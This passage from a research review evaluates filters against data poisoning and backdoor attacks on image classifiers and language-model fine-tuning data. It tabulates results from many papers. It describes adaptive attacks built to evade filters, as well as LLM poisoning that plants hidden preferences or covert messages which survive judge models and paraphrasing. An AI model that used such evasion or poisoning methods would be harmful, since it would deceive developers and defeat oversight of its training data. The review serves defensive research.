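Most comparisons avoid the problem by drawing the trusted set from images the experimenter knows to be clean. This favors filters that need a trusted set, such as Confusion Training and ASSET, over those that don't. A fairer test would repeat the run with one or two poisoned images planted in the trusted set.

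Meta-Sift offers another way to get a trusted set. Zeng and colleagues found that other defenses worked about as well with images picked by Meta-Sift as with randomly chosen clean ones, and sometimes better. Xu and colleagues did something similar with CLIP, a public model trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions, which can sort pictures into classes without further training. Their method scores every training image in two ways:

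1. CLIP estimates how well the image fits its label. A poor fit suggests a false label.
2. A classifier trained on the suspect data for five passes predicts the label. Unusual confidence suggests a trigger.

The method sets aside the worst 20% of images on each score and treats the rest, about 70% of the dataset, as clean.

Xu and colleagues then gave this subset to four methods that repair a backdoored network, and compared the results with those from a clean set of 5% of the training data. The table gives the remaining ASR on CIFAR-10, in percent. The fixed triggers are BadNets and Blended, and the varying triggers come from four attacks, including WaNet.

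| Repair method | Fixed triggers, 5% clean set | Fixed triggers, sifted set | Varying triggers, 5% clean set | Varying triggers, sifted set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-Pruning | 21.7 | 18.2 | 30.9 | 25.2 |
| Mode Connectivity Repair | 51.1 | 1.4 | 47.9 | 24.3 |
| I-BAU | 16.5 | 25.7 | 30.3 | 6.2 |
| Adversarial Neuron Pruning | 21.4 | 18.8 | 1.1 | 0.6 |

The sifted set did better in seven of the eight comparisons. Xu and colleagues think its size is the likely reason, since it has about 14 times as many images as the clean set. The result is therefore weak evidence about contamination. It doesn't contradict Zeng and colleagues, because they tested much smaller sets and mostly different defenses.

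Sifting with CLIP means trusting a model instead of a set of images, and CLIP classifies some kinds of images poorly. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, it gets 13.4% of the digits right, little better than guessing among ten. One attack with varying triggers still had an ASR of 100% on SVHN after the full defense.

The mix of classes in a trusted set matters as well as its size. When Han and colleagues chose SAGE's clean images evenly across classes, two confirmed poisons were enough to find most of the others. When they chose the clean images at random, SAGE needed about five confirmed poisons. They did not test what happens if an expert mistakes a poisoned image for a clean one.

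### The ASR that counts as success

Many papers summarize their results by counting the attacks a defense "succeeded" against, which requires a cutoff. Researchers rarely agree on one, and some papers use more than one. Xu and colleagues count an ASR of 5% or less as a successful defense when they test weakened versions of CLIP. In their test on 17 datasets, they report that the defense stopped every attack except the one on SVHN, although the attack on a dataset of pet photographs still had an ASR of 12.4%.

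The choice of cutoff can change how the filters rank. Han and colleagues ran nine targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, and the table shows how many each filter "stopped" under each of three cutoffs.

| Filter | ASR of 5% or less | 10% or less | 20% or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Meta-Sift | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Confusion Training | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Deep k-NN | 3 | 8 | 9 |
| EPIC | 6 | 8 | 9 |
| SAGE | 9 | 9 | 9 |

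With a 5% cutoff for attack success rate (ASR), EPIC stops twice as many attacks as Deep k-NN. With a 20% cutoff, EPIC, Deep k-NN and SAGE all stop the same number. The loosest cutoff also credits filters for an attack that failed without them. Feature collision at an ε of 8 had an ASR of only 15% with no filter, so Meta-Sift is counted as stopping it even though it left the ASR unchanged.

A cutoff must also suit the attack, because a backdoor attacker can keep trying. The tables of attack success rate (ASR) are more useful than the counts derived from them.

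### Deep k-NN: nearly every poison or almost none

In 2019, Peri and colleagues reported that Deep k-NN removed 799 of 800 feature-collision poisons and all 510 convex-polytope poisons. In 2022, Yang and colleagues found that Deep k-NN lowered the attack success rate of gradient matching only from 25% to 21%. In 2026, Han and colleagues found that it removed between 19 and 219 of 500 poisons, depending on the attack. The table compares the setups.

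| | Peri, feature collision | Peri, convex polytope | Yang, gradient matching | Han, three attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisons per attack | 50 | 5 | 500 | 500 |
| Perturbation bound ε | None | 25.5 | 8 | 8, 16 or 22 |
| k | 5,000 | 50 | Not given | 5,000 |
| Training | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning | From scratch | Final layer only, or from scratch |
| Attacks counted | Successful ones | Successful ones | All | All |
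| Poisons removed | 99.9% | 100% | Not given | 4% to 44% |
| ASR with the filter | 0% | 0% | 21% | 0% to 20% |

The choice of k doesn't explain the gap. Han and colleagues used k = 5,000, the same value Peri and colleagues had used for feature collision, and it is well above twice the number of poisons (500).

The perturbation bound explains much of the disagreement over feature collision. The filter flags a poison only if the image has moved far enough in feature space that most of its neighbors carry another label. The 2019 poisons had no fixed limit, so they could move that far. Under a bound of 8, Deep k-NN found 34 of 500 feature-collision poisons, and under a bound of 22 it found only 115. The attack was also weak under these bounds, and many of its poisons had probably moved very little. Peri and colleagues counted only successful attacks, so they left out the sets in which the poisons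 had barely moved.

For the polytope attacks, the bound can't fully explain the difference in recall. Convex Polytope's bound of 25.5 is close to the 22 that Han and colleagues tried with its successor, Bullseye Polytope, yet recall was 100% for the first and 44% for the second. The attacks also used different numbers of poisons, five for Convex Polytope and 500 for Bullseye Polytope. Because Bullseye Polytope only has to place the average of its poisons at the target, some of the 500 can stay among images with their own label, while each of the five in the older attack has to contribute more to the attack. Nobody has tested this explanation by running both poison counts in one setup.

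The papers may also disagree because they extract features differently. Peri and colleagues took the features from a network trained on clean data. Neither Yang and colleagues nor Han and colleagues say which network they used. In Han and colleagues' results, subtracting the deleted poisons from the total deletions shows that the filter removed between 186 and 188 clean images in each of the nine CIFAR-10 settings. Networks trained anew on each poisoned dataset would be unlikely to produce such similar counts, so the features probably came from a single fixed network, even for the attacks on from-scratch training.

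That would help explain the lowest counts, the 19 to 56 gradient-matching poisons. Those poisons are designed to steer the weights during training, and their features in a fully trained network don't need to resemble the target's. On this attack, the 2022 and 2026 papers agree more than their ASRs suggest, because the larger drop in the 2026 tests probably came from a change in training.

So the 2019 result is sound for the attacks it covered, but Peri and colleagues themselves warned that the filter might be less effective against poisons that don't cluster in feature space near the target's class.

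### EPIC: no cost or a ruined classifier

Yang and colleagues reported that EPIC did not reduce accuracy in transfer learning. De Gaspari and colleagues later found a large drop in accuracy, but in 2026 Han and colleagues again found none. All three groups trained a final layer on top of a frozen ResNet-18.

| | Yang | Han | De Gaspari, CIFAR-10 | De Gaspari, CINIC-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images for the final layer | 50,000 | 50,000 | 500 | 500 |
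| Accuracy without EPIC | 94.7% | 94.6% | 89.5% | 87.8% |
| Accuracy with EPIC | 94.8% | 94.6% | 70–74% | 70–72% |

De Gaspari and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the experimental setup. Yang and colleagues trained the final layer on the full CIFAR-10 training set, the same data used to train the frozen network. De Gaspari and colleagues call this atypical and held back 50 images per class from the network's training, as in earlier work on these attacks.

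Their other tests rule out two more explanations. Switching between the Adam and SGD algorithms changed accuracy by only a few points at the weaker strengths. Using a network pretrained on CINIC-10, a larger dataset with the same ten classes, gave nearly the same loss.

Two differences remain, the number of images and whether the network had already seen them. Both could matter, but the experiments don't separate their effects. A network gives tight, well-separated features to images it trained on, so a few hundred examples would be enough to place the boundaries between classes, and deleting 9,200 of 50,000 then does no harm. The features of unfamiliar images are more scattered, and EPIC deletes isolated images.

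The size of the loss suggests that EPIC deleted a much larger share of the small dataset than the roughly 18% of images it removed in Han and colleagues' runs. Removing 18% would leave 41 of the 50 images in each class, and a cut that small shouldn't lower accuracy by 16 to 20 points. De Gaspari and colleagues don't report how many images were left.

EPIC's strength setting, the share of images chosen as centers, also behaved differently on the small dataset. In from-scratch training, raising it from 0.1 to 0.3 lowered accuracy by about 5 points. In De Gaspari and colleagues' tests, a strength of 0.3 produced classifiers that were right on only 16% to 33% of test images, when random guessing would get 10%. Yang and colleagues had recommended a range of 0.1 to 0.3, which doesn't carry over to 500 images.

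Han and colleagues' result comes from nearly the same setup, so it doesn't independently confirm the claim that EPIC is harmless in transfer learning. A developer with tens of thousands of images that resemble the pretraining data can expect little loss, but one with 50 images per class should expect a large loss. Training the final layer on random subsets of 500, 5,000 and 50,000 images, with the same frozen network, would show where the loss begins.

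### Meta-Sift: keeping the top or deleting the bottom

Meta-Sift selects its clean subset in two passes through the data and finishes in minutes. It can reliably identify about 5% of a dataset as clean, or 2,500 images for CIFAR-10, but its precision falls as the subset grows. Zeng and colleagues consider 5% sufficient for most defenses that need a trusted set.

Han and colleagues used Meta-Sift as a filter by deleting the 1,000 lowest-ranked images. That number was Meta-Sift's default for how many images to keep, and nobody had tuned it for deletion.

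Deleting 1,000 images at random from CIFAR-10 would remove ten of the 500 poisons on average. The bottom of Meta-Sift's ranking contained between 24 and 105, so the ranking was better than chance. On Tiny ImageNet it contained about three of 250 poisons, close to the 2.5 expected by chance.

A ranking can reliably put clean images at the top without isolating the poisons at the bottom. A model trained on clean data gets poisons badly wrong, but it also makes mistakes on hard clean images, such as a truck photographed from an odd angle. Easy images fill the top of the ranking, but hard clean images can displace poisons from the bottom.

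Abad and colleagues found that Meta-Sift left the model with about 12% accuracy on CIFAR-100 but was the best defense they tested on ImageNet.

Meta-Sift's accuracy on CIFAR-100 was nearly the same at a 5% poison rate as with no poison, so the loss in accuracy probably came from the amount of data left. The paper doesn't report how many images Meta-Sift kept, but if it kept its default of 1,000, CIFAR-100 would have had ten per class.

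The same number, 1,000 images, would be one per class on ImageNet, where the networks probably started from pretrained weights. Training on so little data would barely change them, which could explain both the low ASR and the high accuracy. At a 20% poison rate, a dirty-label attack puts about 256,000 poisons into a class with at most 1,300 clean images, so choosing clean ones there would be very hard. But a network that hardly trains doesn't learn the backdoor, however well the filter chose. Testing the pretrained network with no further training would show how much of the result is due to Meta-Sift.

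## Testing against an attacker who knows the filter

The comparisons so far mostly test filters on attacks that existed when the filters were designed. This favors the filters, because their designers can keep improving them until they do well on those attacks before publishing. Attackers can then read the paper and change their poisons in response. An attack designed with knowledge of the filter is called an adaptive attack, and it can reduce the filter's recall from nearly 100% to nearly zero.

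### Five simple filters for linear models

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) gave an early demonstration in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*. They studied availability attacks on linear classifiers, which are much simpler than neural networks. Each of their five filters deleted one kind of example: those far from their class average, those far from it along the line joining the two class averages, those a trained model fitted badly, those poorly described by the data's main directions of variation, or those far from their nearest neighbors.

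Each filter deleted the 5% of each class that it ranked most unusual. The attacker could add poisons equal to 3% of the clean data. If the attacker split them evenly between the two classes, a filter that ranked every poison above all the clean data could have deleted them all.

The attacker knew the clean training data, the test data and the defender's training procedure. Few real attackers would know all of this, but Koh and colleagues argue that a defense should withstand even one who does. They tested each attack against all five filters separately and counted only the smallest increase in error, so an attack that got past four filters but failed against the fifth scored badly.

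| Dataset | Training examples | Error on clean data | Error after the attack, with the best filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7 (handwritten 1s and 7s) | 13,007 | 0.7% | Almost unchanged |
| Dogfish (photographs) | 1,800 | 1.3% | 8% |
| Enron (spam email) | 4,137 | 2.9% | 24% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 25,000 | 11.9% | 29% |

Older attacks did much less damage against the same filters. A 2017 attack produced an error of only 10% on Enron, even after Koh and colleagues had improved parts of it, while their new version produced 24%. Someone who tested only the older attack would have concluded that the filters prevented most of the damage.

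Removing the nearest-neighbor filter and the filter based on directions of variation would not have made the adaptive attacks any more effective on these datasets.

The MNIST-1-7 result is stronger evidence for filtering than a failed attack usually is, since a failed attack alone shows only that one attacker failed. The same three researchers had already proved in 2017 that two of the five filters limit the damage that any attack of this size can do on that dataset, including attacks that nobody has invented yet.

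Koh and colleagues then changed the defender's training algorithm or loss function without telling the attacker. The attacks still worked against four of the filters, but the filter based on training loss now prevented much of the damage. A filter that depends on the trained model may therefore do better when the attacker has to guess how the defender trains. Results for attackers with full and partial knowledge are both useful, as long as a paper reports them separately.

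### Poisons that no longer stand apart

Many backdoor filters for neural networks assume that poisoned and clean images form separate groups in the network's features. *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) tested that assumption. The same group designed Confusion Training.

"Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses" tests four filters on CIFAR-10 against six existing backdoors and two new ones, Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch, designed to weaken the separation between the features of poisoned and clean images. One of the filters, SCAn, checks whether the features of a class look like a mixture of two groups. Each attack used 150 poisoned images labeled as the attacker's class (0.3% of the training set). The table gives recall and attack success rate (ASR) after filtering, in percent, averaged over three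 runs.

| Filter | Recall, six older attacks (average) | Recall, Adap-Blend | Recall, Adap-Patch | ASR left, Adap-Blend | ASR left, Adap-Patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 76.5 | 97.5 |
| Spectral signatures | 77 | 13 | 10 | 62.0 | 93.1 |
| Activation clustering | 33 | 0 | 0 | 76.0 | 97.5 |
| SCAn | 70 | 0 | 0 | 78.2 | 97.5 |
| SPECTRE | 99 | 7 | 0 | 69.0 | 94.8 |

SPECTRE removed at least 96% of the poisons from each older attack, leaving an ASR of at most 8%, but it removed 7% and 0% of the poisons from the two new attacks. Its false positive rate stayed at or below 0.5% across all the attacks, so a developer who saw only the number of deletions would have had no warning that the filter had failed.

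To find out why the filters failed, Qi and colleagues measured how far apart the poisoned and clean examples lay in feature space, from 0 (no separation) to 1 (complete separation). The older attacks scored between 0.26 and 0.47, and the new ones about 0.1. A smaller number of poisons does not explain the result, because SPECTRE still removed 84% of the poisons when the ordinary Blended attack used only 50.

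Evading the filters made the attack less effective when no filter was used. Adap-Blend then succeeded on 76.5% of triggered images, compared with 89% for ordinary Blended. After SPECTRE, however, Adap-Blend's ASR was 63 points higher than Blended's. Both new attacks became much easier to detect when the number of poisons reached about 1,000.

The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the new attacks also altered 150 or 300 images that the recall figures leave out. The results apply only to filters that rely on separation in feature space, so they don't show how Confusion Training or Meta-Sift would do against an attacker who had studied those filters.

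### What a fair test keeps fixed

A fair adaptive test lets the attacker know the filter's method, its settings and any public model it uses. The clean data, the number of poisons, the perturbation bound, the victim's training recipe and the filter's settings stay the same as in the ordinary test. If the attacker gets more poisons or the defender retunes the filter, the two results are not comparable. The experimenter measures recall, the false positive rate and clean accuracy, as well as ASR with and without the filter.

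The attack success rate (ASR) without the filter matters most, because attackers can always avoid detection by making their poisons harmless. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, September 2026) illustrates this well. It filters datasets of images paired with text, using pretrained networks to measure how each example relates to the others, such as whether images with similar captions also look alike. It then deletes the examples that several of these measurements rank as suspicious. Over 19 existing attacks, it had an average recall of 98.4% and a false positive rate of 5.4%.

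Li and colleagues then gave the attacker full knowledge of TraceGuard and adapted three of the attacks by changing the poisoned images, their text or both. They kept the clean examples and the share of poison fixed, and trained with three random seeds. The table shows results, in percent, for the original attacks and some of the adapted versions.

| Attack | Version | ASR without filter | ASR with filter | Recall |
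|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadCLIP++ | Original | 87.4 | 4.2 | 100 |
| BadCLIP++ | Text changed | 86.5 | 4.2 | 100 |
| BadCLIP++ | Images and text changed | 8.1 | 10.2 | 1 |
| MP-Nav | Original | 94.3 | 0.7 | 100 |
| MP-Nav | Images and text changed | 2.6 | 1.0 | 80 |
| Text-Guided Backdoor | Original | 26.5 | 1.6 | 100 |
| Text-Guided Backdoor | Text changed | 33.9 | 16.5 | 12.7 |

Recall alone is misleading in the third row. TraceGuard found only 1% of the poisons, but the adapted attack succeeded just 8% of the time even with no filter, so the attacker had evaded the filter by making the attack mostly ineffective. The filter did fail in the last row, where the attack kept its strength. TraceGuard's recall fell to 12.7% while it deleted 10% of the dataset, so it did little better than deleting examples at random.

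The apparent halving of ASR for that last attack could be due to chance, since the standard deviation across the three seeds was 19 points without the filter and 8 with it. The drop in recall is much clearer.

TraceGuard can also fail when nobody is trying to evade it. In the main comparison, BadCLIP++ poisons made up about 0.3% of the data, and the filter found all of them. When Li and colleagues drew new samples of the data at four poison rates below 5%, the filter found none of the poisons, although it deleted 10% of each dataset. Replacing TraceGuard's pretrained network with a closely related one cut recall on the original BadCLIP++ dataset from 100% to 1%.

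### A new attack can be enough

An attack can defeat a filter that it wasn't designed to beat. *Checkerboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, May 2026), which comes from a different group than EPIC, presented a clean-label backdoor. The attack needs only 20 poisoned images in CIFAR-10, or 0.04% of the training set, with an ε of 10. Without a defense, it succeeded on 95.7% of triggered images.

They tested it on PoisonSpot, a 2025 filter designed specifically for clean-label backdoors. PoisonSpot tracks how each training example affects the model's parameters and compares this with the effect of examples known to be clean. Given 5% of the data as a clean reference, it caught 5% of the poisoned examples and wrongly flagged 74% of the clean ones.

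Deleting 74% of the images at random would have removed about 15 of the 20 poisons. PoisonSpot did much worse than chance because it tended to rate the poisons as safer than ordinary images. Reversing its decisions would have caught 95% of the poisons and deleted 26% of the clean images. Its score was useful for detecting this attack, but the assumption about which scores are suspicious was wrong.

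The result comes from the attack's designers and covers one budget on one dataset. PoisonSpot used more than 100 gigabytes of memory even on CIFAR-10, so the designers couldn't test it on their larger dataset.

"Adaptive" doesn't always mean that the attacker knows the defense. In the section on adaptive defenses in *Checkerboard*, the defender knows what the trigger looks like and tries to remove it from the images. In one test, strong blurring reduced ASR on CIFAR-10 to nearly zero. The attackers then changed the trigger and used 100 poisons instead of 20, which brought ASR back to between 51% and 71%. That last step is an adaptive attack in this report's sense, though it targeted blurring, not a filter, and it is unclear how much of the recovery came from the extra poisons.

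### Several attacks in one dataset

Data collected from the web could contain poisons from several unrelated attackers. In *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks*, Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues (2024) put seven backdoors into CIFAR-10 at once, each with its own target class, poisoning about 8% of the images in total. All seven backdoors worked in the undefended model, and its clean accuracy was about the same as with one attack.

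The table compares the average ASR when each attack was used alone with the average when all seven were used together. Cognitive distillation looks for images in which a small region is enough to produce the network's output. Alex and colleagues used this method and ABL as filters, deleting the most suspicious 15% of the data and retraining.

| Defense | ASR, one attack at a time | ASR, seven at once | Clean accuracy, seven at once |
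|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 81% | 91.8% |
| Activation clustering | 66% | 83% | 91.8% |
| Spectral signatures | 22% | 46% | 90.8% |
| ABL, as a filter | 81% | 64% | 90.7% |
| Cognitive distillation | 51% | 67% | 91.0% |
| BaDLoss | 4% | 8% | 88.4% |

Testing a filter against a single attack can be misleading. Spectral signatures had a removal quota of 15%, nearly twice the total share of poison. Against a backdoor that blends a faint pattern into the image, the attack success rate after filtering was 2% when that attack was alone and 99.8% when the other attacks were also present.

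BaDLoss, the filter that Alex and colleagues propose, trains a network for 30 passes and records the loss on every image after each pass. It then deletes the 40% of images whose losses over training differ most from those of 250 trusted images. On CIFAR-10, it deletes about 20,000 images to remove roughly 4,000 poisons. The other filters in the table deleted much less, and there was no control that deleted 40% at random, so the comparison doesn't show how much of BaDLoss's lead comes from deleting more images.

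The attacks can also strengthen each other. On the GTSRB traffic-sign dataset, a backdoor triggered by a single pixel succeeded 1% of the time when used alone and 93% of the time when combined with the other attacks. Alex and colleagues suggest that another attack, which puts a patch in the same corner as the pixel, made the network sensitive to that corner.

A filter can have high average recall and still miss nearly every poison from one attack. Li and colleagues put 600 poisons from four attacks into a dataset of 100,000 examples. TraceGuard found at least 90% of the poisons from three attacks and less than 1% of those from BadCLIP++. When they reduced BadCLIP++'s share of the 600, overall recall rose from 70% to 86%, though the filter still missed that attack. Benchmarks therefore need to report recall separately for each attack.

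### Why every filter needs an assumption

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that these failures have a common cause. In their view, a trigger is impossible to distinguish from an ordinary feature of the data unless the defender assumes something about the data or the attack. The argument has five steps:

1. A trigger works because it is a feature, meaning a pattern in the training examples that helps predict the label.
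2. Ordinary datasets also contain patterns that appear in few examples and strongly predict a label. A photographer's watermark might appear almost only on pictures of horses.
3. The attacker chooses the trigger, so they can choose one that resembles such a pattern.
4. The same set of images and labels could then come from an attack or from innocent photographers. A filter that has only the dataset to work from must make the same deletions in both cases.
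5. No filter can therefore be right in both cases without some further assumption.

A filter's results hold for attacks that fit its assumption, so they can't support a claim that it detects backdoors in general. This doesn't show that any particular filter fails or that filtering is pointless. An adaptive attack tests what happens when the attacker breaks the assumption.

One reply is to give the filter trusted examples as well as the dataset, as Confusion Training, ASSET and BaDLoss do. The fourth step then doesn't apply in the same way. If the trusted photographs show horses without the watermark, the defender has evidence that the watermark isn't part of what makes something a horse. The defender must instead assume that the trusted set is clean and resembles the rest of the data.

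Another approach is to state what any successful attack must do. Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They define a feature's strength as how much adding one example with that feature changes the model's predictions on other examples that have it. Under that assumption, they derive a detection method with theoretical guarantees.

Alex and colleagues dispute the assumption. They found that networks learned some kinds of poison faster than clean images and others more slowly, and one blended attack switched from slow to fast as its poison rate rose. This evidence is indirect because speed of learning isn't the same as strength in Khaddaj and colleagues' sense. BaDLoss makes the weaker assumption that networks learn poison at an unusual pace, fast or slow.

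Li and colleagues assume that a small set of poisons must have a strong combined influence on training, and that this influence leaves visible patterns in the data, such as repeated phrases. They call the second assumption an empirical prediction that their analysis doesn't guarantee. Their tests on clean data support this caution. As the second assumption predicts, innocent patterns looked like attacks. TraceGuard deleted 5% to 10% of each single-source dataset and 20% of a mixture of sources. Within the mixture, it deleted 41% of the examples from one source and 6% of those from another.

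A developer could also reply that the distinction doesn't matter. If adding a watermark to any picture makes the model answer "horse", the model has a weakness, whoever caused it, and deleting the watermarked pictures might be worthwhile. Some false positives are then less of a mistake, but the developer still loses the data, and the deleted pictures may come mostly from one source or show mostly one kind of subject.

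### Arguments in place of tests

Some papers, such as Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman's on EPIC, argue that an adaptive attack would be difficult but don't build one to test this. The attacks in Han and colleagues' comparison all existed before SAGE, so SAGE's high recall there doesn't show how well it would detect poison from an attacker who knew how it uses its verified images.

Alex and colleagues are more open about the weakness of their filter, BaDLoss. They write that an informed attacker could make poisons whose losses resemble those of clean images, but they don't test such an attack either. Their warning makes BaDLoss easier to judge than a filter whose designers don't discuss the problem.

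An argument that evasion is hard has some value as a prediction but is weak evidence of security. In the TraceGuard experiments, Li and colleagues had reason to expect that hiding the poisons would weaken the attack, and it did when they changed the images in BadCLIP++ and MP-Nav. But the Text-Guided Backdoor evaded the filter and kept its strength, which they could not have learned from the argument alone.

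An adaptive test by a filter's own designers is better evidence than an argument that the filter would hold up, though designers have little incentive to try hard to break their own work. The test is more convincing if the same attacker, with the same effort, can defeat an older filter. When a paper has no adaptive test, its ASR and recall are best read as results against attackers who don't know the filter, and comparison tables should include that caveat beside the filter's name.

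## Filters for language-model training data

Most filters in the earlier comparisons look for images whose features don't fit their labels. Text for fine-tuning a language model usually consists of prompts and answers without class labels, so a filter can't look for examples that are unusual for their class. Researchers have therefore adapted the older filters or replaced them with methods made for text, including other language models that read each example and decide whether to keep it.

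### Counting unwanted answers

An image classifier either outputs the attacker's class or doesn't, but a language model can write anything. The experimenter therefore has to define which of the language model's answers are unwanted, and the attack success rate (ASR) is the share of answers that fit that definition.

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested filters on fine-tuning data that gives a model a hidden preference for one subject: Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Joseph Stalin or the United Kingdom. After training, the researchers asked the model 50 questions, such as which religion it liked best, and counted the answers that named the subject. Models trained on clean data named it 0.25% of the time, so the poison accounts for nearly all of the measured attack success rate (ASR).

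The ASR depends on which answers count as successes. Draganov and colleagues also used a broader count, which for Catholicism accepts any mention of Christianity. In one test on GPT-4.1, the ASR was 64% on the narrow count and 88% on the broad count. A defense that only changed the model's answer from "Catholicism" to "Christianity" would look effective on the narrow count but not on the broad one. The tables below use the narrow count.

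### How text filters choose what to delete

A word-frequency filter compares the suspect dataset S with a reference dataset R. For each word w, it computes

ratio(w) = f(w, S) / (f(w, R) + 1/N)

where f is the word's share of all the words in a dataset and N is the size of R. The filter deletes every example that contains a word with a ratio above a threshold. Draganov and colleagues set the threshold so that the filter would delete at most 5% of a separate calibration dataset.

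A judge model reads the examples themselves. In the basic version, GPT-5.1-mini read up to 1,000 examples, listed any suspicious themes, and then went through the whole dataset and deleted the examples that fit them.

Sentence-embedding filters use a separate network to turn each prompt and answer into a list of numbers. Spectral signatures, activation clustering and SPECTRE can then run on these numbers as they would on image features, and so can Isolation Forest, a general-purpose outlier detector.

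Draganov and colleagues also tested oracle filters, which have information that no real defender would have. The oracle word-frequency filter used a clean version of the same dataset as its reference. They gave the oracle judge the target subject, a description of how the attack worked, and a list of signs to look for. A third oracle was a small language model that they trained to recognize poison, using examples from all four attacks.

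### The Phantom Transfer results

Nine of the paper's 11 data-level defenses are filters. The other two are a control that deletes 10% of the examples at random and a defense in which a model paraphrases every answer without deleting any.

Draganov and colleagues first checked that the filters could stop older attacks. The table lists recall, followed by the false positive rate. "BadMagick" is a trigger word in a backdoor dataset from a language-model suite. The next two datasets contain harmless-looking facts that change the behavior of a model trained on them, and the last two contain messages hidden in the wording of ordinary answers.

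| Dataset | Version | Word frequency | Model as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadMagick backdoor | Basic | 100% / 0% | 100% / 6.0% |
| Hitler persona | Oracle | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0.07% |
| Israeli dishes | Oracle | 0% / 0% | 100% / 0% |
| Two hidden-message attacks | Oracle | – | 100% / 0% |
| Clean data, short answers | Basic | – / 3.6% | – / 7.8% |

The judge therefore works when individual examples contain visible signs of poisoning. The hidden-message tests used GPT-5 as the judge and gave it the codebook, so they are weaker evidence about GPT-5.1-mini, the judge in the other tests.

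Draganov and colleagues used versions of Alpaca, a public dataset of about 52,000 instructions and answers, for their main comparison. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, Gemma-3-12B and OLMo-2-13B on each filtered dataset. The table gives the range of recall over the four subjects, then each subject's ASR averaged over the four models, all in percent.

| Defense | Recall | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | UK | Average |
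|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 63 | 82 | 25 | 34 | 51 |
| Random deletion | 10 | 63 | 82 | 36 | 42 | 56 |
| Word frequency, basic | 4.1–5.1 | 66 | 80 | 23 | 37 | 52 |
| Word frequency, oracle | 4.3–5.4 | 61 | 81 | 36 | 34 | 53 |
| Judge, basic | 0.1–1.2 | 72 | 73 | 33 | 36 | 53 |
| Judge, oracle | 1.4–5.8 | 55 | 72 | 26 | 38 | 48 |
| Paraphrasing | – | 41 | 50 | 16 | 37 | 36 |

None of the four filters deleted more than 6% of the poison. The basic word-frequency filter's threshold allows it to delete 5% of clean text, and it deleted close to the same share of the poison. Draganov and colleagues found that it was mostly reacting to code formatting. The basic judge deleted a smaller share of the poisoned data than of the clean data. In the Catholicism dataset, it removed answers containing random passwords and the first digits of a credit card number.

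The oracle judge found faint traces of the subject. In the UK dataset, it deleted an example that answered a request for two liquids with "Tea. Rain." Most of the other examples were short, correct answers to everyday questions and gave a judge no reason to delete them.

Small differences in the ASR columns mean little, since random deletion came out 5 points worse than no defense. The broad count includes every answer in the narrow count, so it can't be lower for the same set of answers. Yet after paraphrasing, GPT-4.1 scored 60% on the narrow count for Reagan and 44% on the broad one. The two counts must come from separate samples of answers, and the 16-point gap is at least partly chance. Paraphrasing is the only defense in the table with a clear effect, and it has no clear effect for the UK.

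Draganov and colleagues tested the other five filters only on GPT-4.1 mini. The table gives ASR in percent.

| Subject | No filter | Random deletion | Trained poison classifier | Isolation Forest | SPECTRE | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 66 | 66 | 34 | 50 | 56 | 72 | 56 |
| Reagan | 76 | 78 | 56 | 68 | 82 | 78 | 64 |
| Stalin | 65 | 59 | 0 | 76 | 57 | 65 | 49 |
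| UK | 46 | 36 | 36 | 32 | 36 | 36 | 30 |

The trained classifier classified each example as clean or as coming from one of the four attacks. It was right 40% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. It stopped the Stalin attack, which it also identified best.

The classifier's results need a different control from the one in the table. The classifier left between 4,266 and 11,965 examples, depending on the subject, while random deletion of 10% leaves more than 40,000. Some of the drop in ASR for Catholicism and Reagan could come from the smaller dataset. Dataset size can't fully explain the drop for Stalin, though, since the UK attack still reached 36% with fewer than half as many examples.

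### What a wholly poisoned dataset can and can't test

Every example in these datasets was poisoned, as with the availability attacks in APBench, so precision and the false positive rate can't be used to compare filters. The false positive rates Draganov and colleagues report come from separate clean data.

The embedding filters (spectral signatures, activation clustering and SPECTRE) look for a minority that differs from the rest of the data. This experiment had no clean majority to differ from, so they were almost certain to fail. The judges and the oracle word-frequency filter can assess an example without any clean examples in the dataset, so the lack of a clean majority doesn't explain their failure.

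The ASR figures are also less informative than they look. If a filter deletes 90% of a dataset in which every example is poisoned, the remaining 10% is still all poisoned. Draganov and colleagues found that the attack's success depends on the share of the data that is poisoned, not the number of poisoned examples, so the deletion may not weaken the attack.

In smaller runs on Gemma-3, a dataset with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples was as effective at instilling a liking for Catholicism as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean examples, which is also 40% poisoned. Souly and colleagues' backdoors, by contrast, needed a nearly constant number of poisoned documents regardless of dataset size. A likely reason is that a backdoor's trigger appears in no clean text, so clean examples do little to weaken it. A general liking for a subject has no trigger, so ordinary answers to similar prompts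 pull the model back toward its usual opinions.

When share matters, a filter's value depends on how much clean data it leaves behind. Let p be the poisoned share before filtering, r the recall and f the false positive rate. The share afterward is

p(1 − r) / (p(1 − r) + (1 − p)(1 − f))

If half of the data is poisoned and the filter deletes no clean examples, it needs a recall of 89% to reduce the poisoned share to 10%. If all of the data is poisoned, the share stays at 100% unless the filter catches every example. So the low recall in the main table is good evidence that the word-frequency filters and judges failed, but even a better filter could hardly have been detected from the ASR after filtering.

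In one experiment, Draganov and colleagues mixed 25,000 poisoned examples with 25,000 clean ones, which left clean data for a filter to keep. The poisoned examples planted a backdoor that made the model favor Catholicism when prompts were about Reagan. The backdoor survived both the oracle judge and paraphrasing. This is stronger evidence against those two defenses than the main comparison, though an attacker who supplies half of a dataset is still unusually powerful. An attacker could do so if a developer downloads a ready-made dataset, but this is unlikely if thousands of people each contribute a few examples.

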